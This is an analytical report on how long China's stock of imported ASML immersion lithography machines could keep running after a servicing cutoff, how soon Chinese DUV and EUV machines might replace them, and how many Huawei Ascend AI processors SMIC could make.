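The best available estimate is that China had 343 immersion machines at the start of 2026. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) takes this figure from an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which wants a ban on all immersion sales to China. The total includes 270 NXT:1980i machines, 28 that are more advanced, and about 45 that are NXT:1970i or earlier models.

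ASML's figures make the estimate plausible. The centre estimates that China received about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, so China would have taken about 70% of them. The American Enterprise Institute gives nearly the same number for 2024, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* confirms that China took more than half that year.

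ASML's sales figures also roughly fit these counts. The centre puts the cost of those 179 machines at more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. At that price, the 89 machines of 2025 cost about €5.8 billion. ASML's machine sales that year were about €24 billion, and China's share was about a third, or €8 billion. That leaves about €2.2 billion for other kinds of machine.

The figure of 343 is an estimate of machines imported since 2012, some of which may no longer work. Other accounts do not clearly separate imported machines from working ones. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) says more than 300 are thought to be running, while *Lithography War*, by the anonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), puts the number at 350. Most probably still run, because more than half arrived in 2024 or 2025. Many of the machines make memory or older kinds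 of chip, and there is no reliable count of how many make AI processors.

### What happened when suppliers withdrew before

In October 2018 BIS restricted American sales to Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory company that Micron had accused of stealing its designs. Engineers from American toolmakers left Jinhua's new plant within days, and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended their joint work. The plant was still in trial production and did not start mass production on schedule.

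Jinhua's failure is good evidence that a cutoff can stop a factory that suppliers are still helping to set up. It is much weaker evidence about a working factory, because Jinhua lost its source of machines and its partner's technology as well as servicing, and it had no established process to fall back on.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, was already in full production when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in October 2022. BIS restricted sales to YMTC that December. The company reportedly laid off about a tenth of its staff, but it kept making chips, and by early 2025 it was selling flash memory with more layers than the chips it made in 2022. SMIC also lost American engineers in October 2022, and less than a year later Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in SMIC's factories.

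Neither company lost ASML's support completely. ASML stopped its American employees from serving Chinese customers, but its other engineers could still do so. YMTC's chips also depend more on etching and deposition than on very fine lithography. The two cases are good evidence that Chinese factories can keep running without American field engineers, but they don't show how long an immersion machine would keep working without ASML.

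ASML's support for some of these factories was already limited. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive until April 2024, said the company could not use American content when servicing a limited number of Chinese systems. China's advanced factories have kept producing under this restriction, which suggests they have found or stored some parts. Alternatively, few of the restricted machines may have needed an American part so far.

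A fuller test nearly came in 2024. That August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands would not renew some servicing and spare-parts licences expiring at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that advanced machines might become inoperable in 2025. But the Netherlands still had no general ban on servicing as of November 2026, according to 虎嗅网, so the fact that the machines still work doesn't disprove the warning.

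More recently, Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers. According to TrendForce, this cost the company $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year. The affected factories' output since this substantial loss of servicing would be better evidence than any of the older cases, but neither the customers nor Applied Materials has published it.

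### What ASML and others expect

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that a ban on maintenance would not stop the machines. At an event in November 2026, he said that others would take over the work as soon as ASML left (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). He added that this had already happened with other toolmakers' machines and that the factories were still running.

Fouquet knows the machines well, but his company stands to lose substantial revenue from a servicing ban. Analysts usually put ASML's service revenue from China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief warned a servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14–15%. That would be almost €5 billion, far more than the service revenue analysts estimate. 虎嗅网 attributes the same percentages to Bank of America and applies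 them to a ban on both sales and servicing, which is more plausible.

The other companies that Fouquet mentioned may also be poor comparisons. An etching tool has to treat the whole wafer evenly, but it doesn't have to align one pattern with another to within 2.5 nanometres.

The most specific forecast on the other side is from IO+, which says yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months without ASML but doesn't explain where that estimate comes from. The timing is reasonable, because a machine would miss two or three of its six-monthly services in that period and might need a new laser chamber. But "degrade" could mean anything from a small loss of yield to a nearly useless process.

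Earlier reporting was vaguer, with BusinessLIVE (2024) saying that a machine without parts and maintenance would stop working "at some point". At the time, the Dutch government had no plans for a blanket ban on maintenance, but it had not ruled out refusing licences in particular cases. It now objects to the MATCH Act mainly because it thinks Washington should not decide Dutch export policy. It also fears that a ban would speed up China's own development. It has not published an estimate of how long the machines would last.

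The anonymous engineer also opposes a ban, for a different reason. ASML's machines produce data that the chipmakers using them can't see, and ASML uses it to improve its designs. If ASML left, Chinese companies could take the machines apart and get that data, which would help them in the long run. But if the chipmakers can't see the data now, their engineers would also have trouble diagnosing faults in the first months after ASML left. A ban could therefore do the most damage early on and less as Chinese engineers learned.

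### How factories could keep machines running

Factories can stockpile parts before a ban takes effect, and memory makers have stockpiled whole machines. IO+ reports that YMTC and CXMT have bought enough from ASML for three years of expansion. If either company expanded less, it could use some of the new machines to replace failed ones or as a source of parts.

Taking parts from broken machines would also help, especially since almost 80% of the estimated total are the same model. If four identical machines failed, one with a bad laser, one with a bad lens, one with a bad stage and one with bad electronics, engineers could combine the good parts into three working machines. If all four lasers had worn out, engineers couldn't rebuild any of the machines. Reusing parts therefore works best for random failures and does little for a part that wears out on every machine at about the same time.

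It also requires cooperation among the competing companies that own the machines, and each would want to keep its own spares. Beijing could order them to share, but it would first need to know what each one had.

If ASML had to leave China, many of the engineers it has trained there could presumably move to a local service company, although some would worry about losing the chance to work for foreign companies later. 虎嗅网 adds that Nikon, Canon and Chinese toolmakers have some ability to repair such machines, and that there is an active trade in used and refurbished parts. But Nikon and Canon are Japanese, so they could not help if Japan joined the ban.

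The best evidence of local skill is that Chinese factories have already modified ASML's machines. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes upgrades that improve the accuracy, stability and speed of older models. Fudzilla reports that China's newest production lines also use ASML's NXT:2050i and 2100i, which have better stages. People who can fit a better stage can probably replace a worn one. But they did these upgrades while foreign parts were still reaching China, and making the parts is harder than fitting them.

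Chinese companies make many lithography parts. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion duv lithography machines* says that most components of China's new immersion machine are domestic, but that some critical ones come from Japan and that delays at local suppliers have held back output. Those suppliers would have to make parts for both the new machines and hundreds of ASML's, and parts for one design may not fit the other.

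### A decay calculation

If a country starts with N machines and loses a fraction r of those remaining each year, it has N × (1 − r)^t left after t years. A machine counts as lost when it can no longer do its job, even if it still switches on. The table applies this formula to the estimated 343 immersion machines and, separately, to the 298 of them that are NXT:1980i or better. The loss rates of 10% and 30% are assumptions, since neither the precedents nor the forecasts include a measured rate.

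| Machines and assumed annual loss | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All immersion machines, 10% | 343 | 309 | 278 | 250 |
| All immersion machines, 30% | 343 | 240 | 168 | 118 |
| NXT:1980i or better, 10% | 298 | 268 | 241 | 217 |
| NXT:1980i or better, 30% | 298 | 209 | 146 | 102 |

Half the machines would be lost in about six and a half years at a loss rate of 10% a year, and in just under two years at 30%. The lower rate seems more likely for machines making older chips, because those chips tolerate more drift and repairs don't have to be perfect. For 7-nanometre production, the 30% rate is believable if laser parts run out, but probably too pessimistic if Chinese companies can supply them.

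A constant rate is also too simple, because stored parts would keep losses low at first, and then several machines might fail close together as the parts ran out. If a year's worth of parts prevented any loss in the first year and the 30% rate applied after that, China would still have all 343 machines after one year, 240 after two and 168 after three, which is 50 more than the table shows for the third year.

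Machines that eventually fail would also do useful work beforehand. If 10% of the remaining machines were lost each year, the installed machines would do 86% of their normal work over three years. At a 30% annual loss, they would do 62%. These figures use the average of the number of machines working at the start and end of each year. New Chinese-built machines would add little. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts their production at five a year, while even a 10% loss rate would remove 34 machines in the first year.

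However, the number of machines still running overstates how many working chips they would make. Suppose 81% of the machines remain after two years, as they would at the 10% rate, but worse alignment reduces yield from 40% to 30%. Output of working chips would then fall to 0.81 × 30/40, or about 61% of its original level.

But AI chips need only a small part of the total. The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one machine could make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. If a machine runs at 60% of that rate and each advanced wafer needs 120 passes, it could support 12,000 wafers a year, or 1,000 a month. The figure of 120 passes allows for four exposures on each critical layer and counts every step as an immersion step. A factory starting 20,000 advanced wafers a month would then need about 20 machines.

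Even the worst case in the table leaves 102 of the better machines after three years, about five times as many. So if Beijing put AI chips ahead of phones, cars and ordinary memory, a shortage of machines alone probably wouldn't stop production within three years. But a factory can't easily bring in a replacement from somewhere else. Engineers have to take the machine apart, move it, reassemble it and realign it with the others on the line, work that ASML normally does.

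## Judging when Chinese lithography could replace imports

Repairs and stored parts can only delay the loss of ASML's machines. To replace them, China needs its own immersion machines that can print 7-nanometre chips in volume. It would also need EUV machines to make denser chips at a reasonable cost. Chinese companies and research institutes are working on both. Reports of a breakthrough appear every few months, but most concern an early step.

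### From a light source to volume production

A new kind of lithography machine has to reach five milestones before it can replace an import. Its developers first need a light source that is bright and steady enough. Next, they have to combine it with optics, moving stages and software in a working machine. A factory then has to use the machine to make a working chip, and later to reach an acceptable yield. The last milestone is volume production, which takes enough machines, each with a high throughput (the number of wafers it processes in an hour). CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that machines for making the most advanced chips need high throughput as well as precision.

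Assembling good parts into a working machine is especially hard. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parts of an EUV machine produce heat, vibration and contamination that can disturb the other parts. A laser that works well on a test bench may fail inside the machine, or make the mirrors next to it perform worse. Engineers at ASML and its suppliers spent decades learning how to prevent this, and they wrote down little of what they learned.

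ASML also took more than a decade to get from working EUV machines to their use in commercial chip production. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008 and a full prototype in 2010, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Its first EUV machine for volume production followed in 2017, and chipmakers began using EUV commercially in 2019.

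### Chinese immersion machines

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The next day, Potkin (2026), for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and to supply the first to SMIC, Hua Hong (another contract chipmaker) and CXMT.

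Aishengna is a state-owned company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in capital. It took in teams from two older developers, SMEE and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. The Information cited two unnamed sources and Reuters cited one. The Reuters source also said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. ASML still lost about $44 billion in market value on the news.

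Later reports give different numbers of machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September, TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would make 12 by the end of the year. The two companies share an address and staff, so adding the figures would probably count some machines twice. The higher figure may include prototypes, or the target may have gone up.

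ASML ships roughly 130 immersion machines a year, so five machines would be just under 4% of its output. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. If its shipments rise by the same percentage, to 169, and Aishengna makes 20 machines that year, Aishengna's output would be about 12% of ASML's.

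But AI chips alone don't need that many machines. By the estimate in the previous section, a factory starting 20,000 advanced wafers a month needs about 20 ASML machines. If a Chinese machine did half as much work, the factory would need 40. Aishengna would have made 45 by the end of 2028 if it met its targets and then stayed at 20 a year. The more serious doubt is whether the machines can print 7-nanometre chips at all.

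SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025 and aims to use it in production from 2027. TrendForce says the tests still use less complex chips, and that SMIC and other chipmakers still rely on ASML. In principle, the machine can make 28-nanometre chips with single exposures and 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning. But James notes that nobody has published its throughput or its overlay, which is how closely it can line up one pattern with another. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres.

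One of the few published overlay figures for a recent Chinese machine is 15 nanometres. It comes from a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 for an older type of DUV machine. An error of that size would reduce a 19-nanometre gap between lines to 4 nanometres. The immersion machine needs a much smaller overlay error to be useful for multipatterning.

The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008 or 2009. The AI Futures Project puts the 2025 prototype at about ASML's 2007 level. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites analysts at the Swiss bank UBS who think China's abilities are close to ASML's in about 2004, the year ASML shipped its first immersion machine. All three comparisons are rough, because no outsider has measured what the machine can do.

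A machine at this level could still help make AI chips by handling the simpler layers, leaving ASML machines free for the critical ones. Chinese machines could do this years before they could replace ASML's. The previous section assumed 120 passes per wafer, with 48 for critical layers and 72 for everything else. If Chinese machines took over all 72 simpler passes, each ASML machine could support 2.5 times as many wafers (120/48). The real gain would be smaller, because factories already use cheaper machines for many of the simpler layers, and patterns from different makers' machines are harder to line up.

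### Foreign parts in Chinese machines

Some of the Chinese immersion prototypes contain foreign lenses and lasers. TrendForce, again citing the Financial Times, says Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses made by Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML, so Yuliangsheng may have bought them second-hand. If a lens came out of a machine that a Chinese factory could have repaired, using it in a new machine would not increase the number of working machines in China.

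The world depends mainly on Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's American subsidiary, Cymer, for lithography lasers. The leading Chinese developer, Beijing RSLaser, has a prototype for machines of the 90- and 65-nanometre generations, according to Tom's Hardware. But a post on a Chinese financial site said that SMEE's 28-nanometre machine uses a stronger RSLaser laser and is in the last stage of customer testing. Both reports could be true if the stronger laser is new. Huawei is investing in RSLaser and in a lens maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which suggests that it regards lasers and lenses as the weakest parts.

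If parts were cut off, Aishengna would have trouble building more of these machines, and the chipmakers would have trouble repairing the ones they already had.

### Chinese EUV

EUV machines share little with immersion machines. They use light of 13.5 nanometres, which air and glass absorb, so they have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. In ASML's machines, a laser makes the light by hitting droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, optics, mask and vacuum system each took around ten years to bring close to volume production.

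In December 2025, Reuters reported that a state-backed project had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine, completed early that year, produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team built it with help from former ASML engineers, using parts from old ASML machines and the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates were taking parts apart to learn how to copy them. The government wants the machine to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

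The US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and no evidence is public. Gilli and colleagues argue that having a complete machine would help China copy individual parts, but its engineers would not learn from it how to make the parts work together or keep the machine running. ASML trains its own service engineers for nearly a year before they may work alone on an EUV machine.

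Several Chinese teams are separately developing EUV light sources. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source in October 2026. The company says 90% of the parts are Chinese and a commercial version is three to five years away. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines use sources of about 600 watts.

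Photoresist needs a certain amount of light to react, so a source with half the power takes twice as long to expose a wafer. Suppose a machine with a 600-watt source spends 12 seconds exposing each wafer and 8 seconds moving and measuring it, and so processes 180 wafers an hour. The table shows how much weaker sources would slow the machine if everything else stayed the same.

| Source power | Exposure time per wafer | Total time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
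|---|---|---|---|
| 600 watts (ASML) | 12 seconds | 20 seconds | 180 |
| 100 watts (Harbin) | 72 seconds | 80 seconds | 45 |
| 15 watts (Langdao Silex) | 480 seconds | 488 seconds | about 7 |

The comparison is rough, partly because developers don't all measure power at the same point in the machine. It also assumes that the weaker sources can run without stopping. The Harbin source uses an electric discharge, which wears out the electrodes. TrendForce says that using a laser for part of the heating reduces this wear, but that the method still has trouble matching ASML's in performance and reliability.

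Another team, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, makes EUV light from tin with a different kind of laser. It turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% that James gives as the commercial minimum. To produce as much light as a system at that minimum, the laser would need to be 1.6 times as powerful. Tsinghua University has a more ambitious plan to make EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but it is still an academic project.

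Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Star (*China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that China could manage a one-off demonstration but probably couldn't build a machine for volume production within ten years. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. Even a finished machine would need special photoresist, mostly from Japan, and mask blanks that only two or three companies make.

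By December 2026, none of the main Chinese projects had publicly demonstrated commercial production of advanced chips.

| Project | Milestone reached | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aishengna and Yuliangsheng immersion machine | Working machine, in factory tests on simpler chips | 7-nanometre chips, with known yield and throughput |
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Machine that produces EUV light | A working chip |
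| Harbin EUV source | Light source, about 100 watts | Higher power, reliability and a complete machine |
| Langdao Silex EUV source | Light source, 15 watts | Much higher power, reliability and a complete machine |

### Forecasts from ASML's history

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked with the publication The Substrate to estimate when Chinese immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips would each reach large-scale commercial use. Both estimates are for the last milestone, volume production.

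The forecast starts from a base rate, meaning how long similar development took in the past. ASML has almost the whole immersion market and is the only maker of EUV machines, so its history is the only one available. For their first estimate, the forecasters measured how long the world's chip industry took to go from its first work on a technology to commercial production, then added that time to the year Chinese work began. For the second, they matched China's latest machine to an old ASML machine and added the time ASML needed from there.

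| Goal and method | Time taken outside China | Starting point in China | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, whole industry, early | 30 years (1988–2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion, whole industry, late | 27 years (1991–2018) | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion, matching machines, early | 8 years (2007–2015) | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion, matching machines, late | 11 years (2007–2018) | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
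| EUV, whole industry, early | 23 years (1997–2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, whole industry, late | 23 years (1997–2020) | Huawei's larger role, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, matching machines, early | 12 years (2008–2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, matching machines, late | 14 years (2006–2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The forecasters took the middle of each range as their median, which gives about 2035 for immersion by either method, and 2038 or 2041 for EUV. Both methods use the same company's history and mostly end with the same event, TSMC's first 7-nanometre production in 2018, so their agreement on immersion is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The ranges come from choosing different start and end dates, so they don't represent probabilities, such as a 90% chance of success between 2032 and 2038.

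The result also depends on which ASML machine is used for comparison. If Chinese machines in 2026 are where ASML was in 2004, as UBS thinks, China is 22 years behind and the same method gives 2037 to 2040 for immersion. If they already match the NXT:1950i of 2009, China is 17 years behind and the range becomes 2032 to 2035.

The AI Futures Project lists several reasons why China could develop lithography machines faster than ASML did. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip those that didn't, such as xenon, which ASML tried in its EUV source before switching to tin. They can also study ASML machines, hire people who worked on them, and use stolen designs. The third round of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, with lithography among its targets. AI could speed up software and simulation, although many experiments still have to happen in a laboratory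 or factory.

It also lists reasons to expect slower progress. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders when they began working on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. ASML could test its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which had more experience than SMIC has now. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's, and a toolmaker can't improve a machine much if nobody uses it on real wafers.

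The forecasters don't combine these points into a new date, but they say that any forecast in the 2020s needs strong justification. Starting from its 2025 prototype, China would have to move twice as fast as ASML did to finish by 2029 what took ASML eight years. At that speed, covering the longer 11-year period would take until 2030 or 2031. For EUV, moving twice as fast as ASML would give 2031 or 2032.

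Chinese immersion lithography seems likely to develop somewhat faster than the base rate implies, because part of the time between 2007 and 2018 went into developing the 7-nanometre process itself, including its transistors and multipatterning methods. SMIC already runs such a process on ASML machines, so it can try a Chinese machine on one layer at a time and compare the result with ASML's. This makes the early 2030s more plausible for immersion than the table suggests, but it does not help with EUV, because no Chinese factory has an EUV process.

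### Whether the July reports refute the forecast

The forecast was about factories using Chinese machines to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale. The reports about Aishengna, which came out about a month later, in July, were about the first few machines going to factories for testing. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) compared the two and suggested that the machines had arrived almost a decade early, but ASML went through the same testing stage many years before TSMC made 7-nanometre chips.

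The forecasters also knew about the prototype at SMIC and the plan to mass-produce it from 2027. They expected the 2027 version to be similar to the NXT:1950i. Starting production in 2026 is therefore a little earlier than planned. If the machine matches the NXT:1950i, the dates become one year earlier, shifting from 2033–2036 to the 2032–2035 calculated above.

Gilli and colleagues go further and say that five machines spread among several chipmakers mean the design is still in development, despite the talk of mass production. UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's seemingly far more pessimistic forecast, because China could build dozens of machines a year for 28-nanometre chips well before its factories could rely on them for 7-nanometre chips.

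The forecast is of limited use for judging a cutoff because it covers when Chinese machines will be good enough for large-scale commercial use, a standard ASML met in an open market. After a cutoff, a factory could not buy new ASML machines and might accept a much slower machine or a lower yield. Liu (2026), in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, reports that ASML's dominance is not at risk unless the United States steps in. A sales ban would give SMIC a strong reason to use machines it would otherwise avoid, so China could have a poor but usable substitute before the mid-2030s.

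### RAND's experts and crowd

*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, compares two ways of forecasting technology competition, using China's lithography as the example. Six experts used the Delphi method, in which people make anonymous forecasts, discuss them and then revise them. They completed three rounds in one day. About 80 members of an online forecasting platform answered the same questions over five weeks in autumn 2024.

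In *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce, before 1 January 2026, immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. Prototypes did not count. The initiative also asked whether a Chinese organisation would produce or sell, before 2030, EUV machines capable of 90 wafers an hour. With the timings assumed earlier, 90 wafers an hour would require a light source of about 225 watts, 15 times as powerful as Langdao Silex's.

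| Question | Experts | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machine, before 2026 | 25% | 37% |
| EUV machine, before 2030 | 10% | 45% |

No qualifying immersion machine had appeared publicly by the deadline. The experts had given that outcome a 75% chance and the crowd had given it 63%, so the experts were closer. This is weak evidence that they are better forecasters, since a difference of that size on one question could be luck. The crowd also had less reason to try hard, because RAND did not score these questions.

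The EUV answers differ much more. *兰德想预测中国光刻机的未来，但它问错了问题* (2026), a critical review by the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that one expert first gave EUV a 75% chance, but by the third round all six were between 10% and 15%. They may have learned from each other or given in to group pressure. Crowd members who joined in the last week raised the average, mostly because they expected political will and money to overcome the lack of time. Guancha also says the crowd cited the Shenzhen prototype, but news of it came out a year after forecasting closed.

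The experts' 10% is easier to defend than the crowd's 45%. RAND's EUV question has a lower threshold than the AI Futures Project's, since it doesn't require commercial 5-nanometre chips. But only three years passed between ASML's first volume EUV machine in 2017 and TSMC's 5-nanometre chips in 2020. Subtracting three years from the AI Futures Project's earliest date, 2037, gives 2034, which is still well after RAND's deadline. To meet that deadline, China would have to go from a prototype that had made no chips to a production machine in under five years.

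### Other machines, materials and software

China is much closer to replacing imports in etching and deposition, where the Chinese-made share is already above 40%, than in lithography, where it is 18%. Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by 2025 sales. James confirms that the lithography share consists mostly of machines for packaging and older chips. The Chinese-made share in measurement and inspection was 25% in 2025.

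The flash-memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions. It is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce. This is better evidence that Chinese machines can replace imports than a market share is, because YMTC has to make chips it can sell. But flash memory is the easiest kind of advanced chip to make with mostly Chinese machines, because its lithography is less demanding.

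Since the end of 2025, Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies. The rule gives Chinese toolmakers customers and experience, and it will raise the domestic share of equipment. But a chipmaker can meet the requirement with etching and cleaning tools while still buying all its lithography machines from ASML, so a higher share does not necessarily make a factory independent of imports.

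To raise the yield of a new lithography machine, engineers have to measure where its patterns went wrong, and the American company KLA leads the market for the inspection equipment they use. Every lithography machine also needs a track, a machine that coats the wafer with photoresist and develops the pattern after exposure. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. Its Chinese competitor Kingsemi has reached the 28-nanometre generation and is working on the 14-nanometre one.

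Photoresist may be as hard to replace as the lithography machine. Four Japanese companies sell 72.5% of the photoresist for 193-nanometre light, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the immersion kind. A chipmaker can't easily switch suppliers, because a new photoresist has to work with its lithography machines, track and etching process. A photoresist from the Chinese supplier Nata passed a customer's tests in 2020, but Tom's Hardware says the company has sold little of it since. The chairman of another Chinese supplier, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of the country's most important advanced photoresists to take five more years.

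More than 100 Chinese developers of chip design software compete for a small share of the home market, which probably spreads engineers and money too thinly. In a February 2026 article, Chinese chip executives and academics called their industry "small, fragmented and weak", TrendForce reports. Losing access to foreign design software would do harm more slowly than losing photoresist, because engineers can keep using installed programs for a time, while a factory uses up photoresist every day.

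### Common mistakes in reading the news

Counting every announcement as new progress is a mistake. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder said the company had built a 28-nanometre machine, then deleted the post. Two years later, a government contract with SMEE started rumours about the same machine, but the contract was for the 110-nanometre model. In March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but nobody ever confirmed the report.

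Companies and officials have reasons to publicise early results. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites Korean experts who say that state-funded teams need to show progress and attract more money, and that Beijing may want to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

Official targets are also a poor guide to when Chinese machines will be ready. The technical plan behind "Made in China 2025" called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The reports of immersion production came more than a year and a half after the immersion deadline, and those machines still had to pass factory tests. The plan also called for Chinese companies to supply half of all 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, but SMEE has sold almost none.

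A first domestic machine doesn't end dependence on imports. SMEE built a prototype of its 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and still had no regular sales of it 15 years later. Aishengna's first shipment is a better sign, since chipmakers are testing the machine. But they would still need foreign photoresist, and perhaps foreign lenses and lasers, to keep using it.

Forecasts can mislead in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for large-scale use of Chinese 7-nanometre-capable machines was 2035, and the latest date in its range was 2038. The Tom's Hardware headline said China would complete its first such machine "by 2038", although the first machine would come years before large-scale use.

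Chipmakers' actions would provide more useful evidence. If SMIC published the yield of wafers made with Aishengna's machine, or a teardown showed that the machine had printed critical layers of a 7-nanometre chip, replacing imports in the early 2030s would look much more likely. Repeat orders would also be strong evidence, especially from a chipmaker that could still buy from ASML. For EUV, the next result to look for is a wafer patterned by the Shenzhen machine.

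## Counting the processors Chinese factories can make

SMIC probably has enough foreign lithography machines to keep making AI processors for several years after a cutoff. Its monthly output of these processors is roughly the number of wafers it starts each month multiplied by the share used for AI chips, the number of dies per wafer, and the yield.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. Dividing its area by the area of a die gives too high a count, because rectangular dies don't fit neatly along a round edge. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

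dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

For a die of 400 square millimetres, this gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143.

Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950 each need two processor dies, and some packages fail during assembly, so the number of finished chips is less than half the number of good dies. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, 100 good dies make 50 packages, of which 40 work.

Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it. If processor wafers take about as long, the chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026.

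### Yield and die size

The simplest yield formula is Y = exp(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. It assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die.

In Epoch AI's earlier example, 70% of the 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, so the defect density D is −ln(0.70)/137, or 0.0026 defects per square millimetre (0.26 per square centimetre). At that density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have an average of 2.08 defects, and its yield would be exp(−2.08), or 12%, as in the example. The table uses the same defect density for Huawei's AI chips.

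| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Very large AI die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies so much smaller than the 910C's. Most of the 950's dies have to come from SMIC, and at this defect density, one SMIC wafer provides enough good dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. A 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic speed, so the smaller dies still more than double the computing power from each wafer.

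The formula is probably too pessimistic about large dies. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and an AI chip has many identical processing units, so its maker can switch off a broken one and still sell the chip. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 main processing units switched on. But the formula leaves out faults such as poor alignment, which can ruin a whole wafer whatever the die size.

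Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, so the next table uses several defect densities. It shows how many Ascend 950s a factory could make in a year from 10,000 wafers a month, assuming 80% of packages work. The lowest density is close to what TSMC has reported for its mature 7-nanometre process.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 67% | 4.6 million |
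| 0.26 | 35% | 2.4 million |
| 0.50 | 14% | 0.9 million |

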